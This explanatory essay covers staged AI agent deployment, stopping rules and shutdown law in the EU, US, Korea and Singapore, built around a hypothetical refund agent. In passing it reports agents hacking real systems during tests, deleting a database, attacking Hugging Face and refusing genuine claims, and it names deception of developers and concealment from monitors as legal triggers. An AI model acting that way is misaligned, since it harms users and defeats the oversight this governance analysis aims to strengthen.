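Drug developers usually give a new drug to a few dozen people first, then to hundreds, then often to thousands. Before a trial starts, researchers write down which harms they will count, when they will examine the results, and which results will end the trial. In many large trials, an independent committee examines the results as they arrive and advises whether to continue. Developers justify each new stage with a completed trial that showed acceptable harm and some sign of benefit.

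Researchers fix these rules beforehand partly because repeated checks increase the risk of a false result. If they test a useless drug once at the usual 5% standard, they have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it works. Checking five times as the results accumulate, and stopping at the first success, raises that chance to about 14%.

The shoe firm could write a similar rule for its pilot, such as stopping the agent if three of the first 100 refunds are wrong. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong would trigger this rule about 8% of the time, and one that gets 5% wrong would trigger it 88% of the time. Suppose that after the third wrong refund the manager decides that one of them was the customer's mistake, and lets the pilot continue until there is another. If she always did this, the chance of stopping the worse agent would fall to 74%. She may be right about that customer, but she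 should have defined what counts as a wrong refund before the pilot began.

Trials are too small to reveal rare harms, so researchers often continue to study a drug after its approval. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned to follow 1,250 patients given a painkiller. If none developed liver problems, the 3/n rule would show that the drug caused them in fewer than 2.4 of every 1,000 patients. But about 16 cases were expected anyway, so the study also needed a comparison group to tell whether the drug made any difference. The shoe firm needs a comparison too, because its clerks also pay some wrong refunds. It should have them handle a random share of the complaints during the pilot, or it won't know whether the agent is worse.

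A stopping rule can also miss harm that nobody thought to count. A pilot designed to stop only if the agent makes wrong payments will continue even if the agent is refusing genuine claims.

### The release of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual ability to find and exploit security flaws, to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. At this first stage, it relied mainly on choosing who could use the model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company as saying that before a wider release it had to make progress on safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards on a less dangerous model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company said that it had not yet built safeguards that were robust enough and that, as far as it knew, no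 other developer had either.

On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. It passes requests on certain dangerous topics to a weaker model, which Anthropic says happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Approved users could get the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, as Claude Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic brings Mythos to the masses with Claude Fable 5* (2026), testers inside and outside the company had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards generally.

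Even so, someone found a way around the safeguards within weeks, which led to both models being temporarily withdrawn. The 1,000 hours of testing were good evidence that the safeguards were hard to defeat, but not that nobody would defeat them. Even if attackers worked as the testers did, the 3/n rule would allow for as many as one success every 333 hours, and the users of a popular model can together reach that total in minutes.

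The condition for wider release was also hard for outsiders to check. The statement Willison quotes requires progress on safeguards but doesn't specify how much, and Anthropic decided for itself when it had made enough. The release came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to go public, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). This doesn't show that the filing influenced the decision. But if Anthropic had published a measurable threshold in April, outsiders could have checked in June whether the evidence met it.

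The stages controlled who could use the model but didn't cover every place where it could act. Mythos 5 broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests that took place before release or separately from it. Anthropic has kept the two versions, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current pair.

### Stages that nobody decides to pass

A firm can also move to the next stage without noticing. Joshi, Finin and colleagues call this authority creep, and the article they cite on financial firms describes the result: "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". Joshi and colleagues add that responsibility is often divided between a product team that owns the model, engineers who own the infrastructure and a compliance team that owns the policy, so nobody can later work out who authorised an action.

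*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent should gain autonomy only after demonstrating that it is reliable and safe. That principle fails if nobody notices that the agent has entered a new stage. A new stage can begin when the agent gets a higher payment limit, a new tool, a new type of customer or simply more work. The shoe firm's agent would enter one every December, when its workload rises, even if nobody changed its settings.

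Under the European trading rules, an algorithm that reaches its set number of repetitions stops automatically until someone turns it back on, so doing nothing leads to the safer result. The shoe firm could likewise let each higher limit expire, as a saved permission does, so that the limit returned to its previous level unless someone reviewed the evidence.

Firms also need rules for moving an agent back to an earlier stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for clear criteria for releasing, updating and retracting an agent. Without such criteria, a manager who wants to reduce the agent's work has to justify the change after a year of apparent success.

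### A schedule for the refund agent

The 3/n rule can help the shoe firm set its schedule. Suppose the firm wants to be 95% confident that serious faults, such as payments to a thief, will average no more than three a day at the next stage. If the agent will handle M refunds a day at that stage, 3/n × M must be no more than 3, so n must be at least M. Before each increase, the firm therefore needs as many clean refunds as the agent will handle in one day at the new volume.

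| Current refunds per day | Next stage | Time needed if the firm notices every serious fault | Time needed if it notices one in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 10 days | 30 days |
| 200 | 2,000 | 10 days | 30 days |
| 2,000 | 14,400 | 8 days | 22 days |

The firm reaches ten refunds a minute in four weeks with good detection, but needs almost twelve weeks with detection as poor as Birch's. Better alarms therefore let it grow faster, although building them delays the start. The firm also needs to repeat its shutdown drill before each increase, because a run without faults doesn't test how quickly people would stop a faulty one.

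If a serious fault occurs, the firm should find and correct the cause before it starts counting again. Otherwise it may be giving a bad agent more chances to pass by luck. An agent whose true failure rate is 3/n has a 5% chance of passing the test in one attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

An update from the supplier also restarts the count, but the firm need not go back to 20 refunds a day. Software engineers often give a new version only a small share of the work at first, a practice called a canary release. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes canary releases for agents that modify themselves. Engineers first freeze the new version and test it. It then runs with limits on, for example, its users, tools, data and spending, and becomes permanent only if it meets criteria they set beforehand. If it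 fails, they restore the old version.

The shoe firm could send a tenth of its refunds to the updated agent, which would produce 14,400 results in ten days while the old version handled the rest. Restoring the old version after a failure wouldn't recover money the new one had already paid out, so the trial would still need its own payment limit.

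## What the law requires before an agent operates

As of December 2026, none of the main AI rules in the European Union, the United States, South Korea or Singapore would stop the shoe firm from launching its refund agent without a log or an off-switch. If it runs drills and counts clean refunds before each increase, it does so by choice. Lawmakers have written duties involving feedback, audit and shutdown, but most don't apply yet, cover only certain systems or begin only after an incident.

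| Instrument | Who must do what | When the duty arises | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers build in logging and a stop function, and plan how to monitor the system; deployers suspend use if they see a risk | Logging, stop function and plan before release; suspension afterwards | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of the riskiest models assess and reduce the risks; the European Commission may order a withdrawal | Before and after release | In force |
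| US Executive Order 14,409 | No developer has to do anything; developers may give the government early access | Before release | In force |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers keep the ability to shut their models down, and report incidents | The ability at all times; reports and shutdown orders after an incident | Bill in committee |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models report critical safety incidents | After an incident | California's in force; New York's current version starts in January 2027 |
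| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Developers, providers and users carry out an emergency shutdown when a government agency asks | When people are in imminent danger | In force |
| South Korea's Framework Act on AI | Operators monitor and respond to safety accidents; providers of high-impact AI assign human oversight | During operation | In force since January 2026 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Firms should test agents, keep records and monitor them | Before and after deployment | Voluntary |

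### The stop function in the EU's AI Act

Of these laws, the AI Act comes closest to requiring feedback, audit and shutdown mechanisms before deployment. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which companies use for listed purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, or as safety components of regulated products. Before release, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must make sure that the system automatically records events as it runs, and that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The provider must also plan how it will monitor the system after release.

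Perez explains that the provider has to assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation and describe them in the instructions for use. But the Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one, so it is unclear whether a payment run that stops after 250 of 400 refunds would qualify. The stop provision also doesn't require anyone to time a shutdown drill, or to repeat it when the agent takes on more work. The provision therefore reaches only the second of the four strengths of the precedence claim, a mechanism that somebody has built.

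Other duties begin once the system is running. The deployer, the firm that uses the system, must monitor it. If the deployer has reason to think that even correct use may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority. The provider must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. The authority can order a recall, which may include disabling the system, but it has no power to use the stop function itself.

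These deadlines are much too long to stop a fast agent. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. Reports that arrive days later help the authority audit what happened and warn other users, but stopping the agent depends on the deployer noticing the fault. The deployer has to judge the risk largely from the provider's instructions, and the Act gives it no independent way to find risks the provider missed.

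### What counts as before

The high-risk duties take effect when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. Placing it on the market means supplying it for the first time in the EU for distribution or use, whether or not anyone pays. Putting it into service covers the first supply to a deployer and a company's own first use of the system for its intended purpose. The duties therefore apply to a firm that builds an agent to screen its own job applicants, even if it never sells the agent.

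The Act generally exempts research and testing before that point, except tests in real-world conditions. A developer testing in an environment it believes is closed would usually be exempt, although the Hugging Face incident began in such a test.

Companies also have longer to prepare than the Act first allowed. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but days earlier the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

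The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, which are supposed to tell companies how to meet the Act's general requirements. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the main standards were still confidential working drafts early that year. The cybersecurity standard was also drafted before security researchers published their main catalogues of attacks on agents.

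The postponement supports the case against early rules, because lawmakers required a stop function in 2024, before engineers had agreed on how to build one for an agent. But it also delays simple requirements. Companies can keep logs without waiting for a European standard, but the Act won't require them to do so for the next year.

The duties may not cover some agents even after they start to apply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe an exemption for systems already on the market by a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A company therefore has a reason to launch before the deadline and delay redesigning its agent, which is the opposite of what the precedence claim recommends.

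### Which agents are high-risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover agents, but describes the Commission's thinking on them as "only preliminary".

An agent's classification depends mainly on its purpose. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a customer-service agent that pays refunds normally has to meet only the Act's transparency rules, such as telling customers they are dealing with an AI, though other laws, such as those on data protection, also apply. The same agent would be high-risk if it helped decide who gets credit. A recruitment agent that ranks applicants is high-risk even if it never handles money.

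General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their users can give them almost any task. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an agent counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of uses and doesn't consistently exclude the high-risk ones. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting job applications. A strict reading of this rule could cover many of the agents now on sale. The guidelines are a draft, though, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

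Companies can't avoid the high-risk classification by dividing up the work or adding a person. If several agents feed information to a system that makes a decision, the draft treats them all as a single system, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox adds that human involvement doesn't change the classification either. An employee who approves each decision is part of what the Act requires of a high-risk system.

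If the shoe firm tells its refund agent to rank applicants for a warehouse job, it changes the agent's purpose and may take on the provider's duties, including the duty to supply a working stop function. The original supplier must still cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but Perez observes that the Act requires this help for certification, not for stopping the agent. Responsibility can therefore move to the company less able to stop the agent.

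Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to begin by listing all the agent's external actions, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Few companies could compile or update such a list without an audit mechanism.

For now, the EU has more power over the models that agents run on than over most agents themselves. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A model's autonomy and use of tools can count towards its designation as a systemic risk, which brings further duties. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. It can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and, if the provider refuses, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever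 is higher. Such an order would affect every customer of the model, so it is a poor remedy for one badly supervised agent.

### Executive Order 14,409

No US federal law requires an AI company to be able to stop its systems. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement with developers under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

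The order therefore encourages the government to review a model before release but gives nobody the power to delay or block its release. It also assigns security tasks to five officials without naming one to lead them, as Perez points out. Voluntary arrangements can still have some effect. In June, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although it objected.

In September, the President and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends four layers of control and audit: controls inside the company, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee. It doesn't mention stopping a running system, and nobody can enforce it in court.

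### The AI Kill Switch Act after the elections

The AI Kill Switch Act would create the first government power in the United States to stop a running AI system. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules for the large developers the bill covers. Each developer would have to remain able to shut down or restrict its models, for example by suspending a single pattern of use, and to report any incident within 15 days of learning of it.

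The U.S. House of Representatives text lists deaths, economic damage, loss of control and interference with a shutdown as triggers for an order. It also lists a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. This last trigger requires no damage, so the government could act on an early warning if somebody had detected the concealment.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify this, for example by inspecting the site. A company that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. These steps allow some auditing after a shutdown, but the bill doesn't tell companies which records to keep beforehand.

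Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties. OpenAI wasn't offering the research prototype that most of the July agents used, so the bill might not have applied to it even without the exemption for structured testing.

In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Otherwise it will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, and someone will have to reintroduce it. His position is stronger than in July, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November, and their party will control both chambers.

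Passage is far from certain. Before the elections, President Trump threatened to veto Democratic legislation, though AI safety has support in both parties (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). In September, the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, a shutdown bill from Republican Senator John Kennedy.

Two other House bills focus on audit. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards institute write standards for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and transparency reports from the most advanced developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). As introduced, the bill would also bar states from adding their own requirements in those areas. A sponsor's outline from November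 would instead let states keep stricter rules, but the revised text hasn't appeared.

### State laws

American states mostly require companies to report or disclose. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Neither law counts deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, and the Kill Switch Act also excludes some tests.

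If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Neither law specifies what the authority should do next or gives it the power to stop the model, so the police would probably have to ask the developer to stop it.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative they controlled, and to state in advance the conditions for doing so, but the governor vetoed it. The state does have one binding stop rule, in its AI Transparency Act, but it concerns labels. If a customer modifies a licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, though other customers can keep using the system.

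From January 2027, Colorado will let people harmed by certain automated decisions request human review. This lets them contest a single decision, but it works as a feedback mechanism only if the company also uses the reviews to correct the system.

### South Korea and Singapore

South Korean law provided for emergency shutdown before modern agents existed. Under the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function.

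The country therefore has a duty to use a shutdown switch, but nothing requires it to have one. Its newer Framework Act on AI doesn't require one either. The act requires operators to manage risks and respond to accidents, and lets the minister order an end to violations after an investigation, but it mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it. Perez also doubts that the older power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no institution is prepared to use it.

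Singapore had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI covers more of the safeguards agents need than most of the laws above, including limits on their access, testing before deployment, gradual rollout and monitoring afterwards. Firms can ignore it without penalty, but the government can revise it without waiting for a legislature, which is an advantage while people are still learning how agents fail.

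### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government had an advanced AI system stopped without any law written for that purpose. On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those it employed.

The government's reason was that someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Amazon researchers had found a method that let Fable 5 identify security flaws and show how to exploit them. The government cited national-security authorities, but it didn't publish the order, specify its legal basis or disclose a particular security finding. Executive Order 14,409 could not have provided that legal basis.

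Anthropic obeyed but disputed the evidence. It argued that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

A method that others already knew could still be dangerous if a more capable model made it more useful, but outsiders couldn't check whether the danger justified withdrawing the models without seeing the government's evidence. No public rule set out what Anthropic had to show to restore access. Access returned once the company had a filter against the method, which suggests that the two sides settled on a test as they went along.

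Stopping access was technically easy, but Anthropic had no way to block only some uses. It cut off everyone in response to an order about foreigners, and a filter aimed at the actual problem took more than two weeks. Companies that can suspend a single pattern of use from the start would be able to keep serving their other customers in a case like this.

The Kill Switch Act would require that ability, but it probably wouldn't have authorised the June order. Getting around a filter doesn't necessarily make a model pursue an unintended goal, and there was no sign of ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The government would still have had its export controls. A shutdown law can therefore leave the older, less defined powers in use unless Congress limits those too.

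### Seven of forty instruments

Many other laws share these weaknesses. Perez found binding stop requirements in only seven of the forty instruments he surveyed: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, both Korean acts, two Chinese regulations and Vietnam's AI law. Only three of the seven are aimed at a system in operation: the EU's, the older Korean act and Vietnam's. The others mostly apply to a service or its use, for example by requiring the suspension of a chatbot that produces illegal content.

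Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension or recall.

None of the forty instruments provides a full procedure for stopping an agent. Perez identifies several missing parts:

- **Coordination.** None provides for stopping an agent in several places at once.
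- **Infrastructure.** None covers the servers on which an agent runs, the processors or the power supply.
- **Preservation.** None gives a complete account of what people must save during a stop. One of the Chinese regulations partly does, since it requires providers to keep the relevant records.
- **Restarting.** None fully explains when a system may resume.
- **Independent evidence.** Most rely on the company to notice the danger and report it.

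The survey probably understates how much law on shutdown exists. Perez left out laws that govern older activities in which people now use AI, which would exclude the European trading rules that require a kill function. The shoe firm's payments may also come under banking rules that don't mention agents. A count of instruments also gives a voluntary corporate policy the same weight as the AI Act. Even so, the gaps matter for general-purpose agents, which no single industry's rules fully cover.

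### Should a government be able to order a shutdown?

A public power to order shutdowns is most useful when a company won't stop a system that is harming other people. The company would lose revenue by shutting the system down, and others may bear most of the harm if it keeps running. The company may also misread the evidence, as OpenAI's staff did in June. The government has already used export controls to force a withdrawal, so a statute that defines when it can order a shutdown and gives companies a right of appeal could give them more protection than they have now.

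A power to order a shutdown wouldn't have helped Hugging Face during the attack, because an official wouldn't have known which company to send the order to. Nobody at Hugging Face knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Agents need traceable identities before such a power can work against an attack of unknown origin.

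Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks lawmakers should require monitoring rather than a shutdown mechanism. Giella quotes him as arguing that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down. His priority fits the shoe firm's invented figures, in which detection saved far more than the shutdown switch did. But a company can be slow to stop agents even when they aren't resisting. OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down all the versions involved in July.

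The most serious danger is that a government could misuse the power to shut down models, for example to punish a company that had criticised it or as a threat in a contract dispute. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, says the bill's catch is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. Later administrations would inherit the same power.

Under the bill, an order must be proportionate to the incident, the Secretary must report it to Congress, and the company can ask a federal appeals court to review it. But an appeal to the Secretary doesn't suspend the order. The June episode lasted less than three weeks, so a similar dispute could easily end before a court ruled. By then the company might have permanently lost customers.

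A justified shutdown order can also hurt people who rely on the system. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that build on the most advanced models. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules. An emergency order need only fit the nature and immediacy of the incident, and the Secretary doesn't have to weigh the harm from the shutdown itself. The bill doesn't compensate customers or specify when a shutdown must end.

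Congress could correct these omissions without giving up the power to stop a model. It could require the Secretary to choose the narrowest effective stop, disclose the evidence to an independent reviewer and state what the company must show before it can restart. It could also make orders expire unless the Secretary renewed them. This would limit abuse, but it would put a dangerous model back in service if officials missed the deadline, so a judge might need to approve the restart where the risk was severe.
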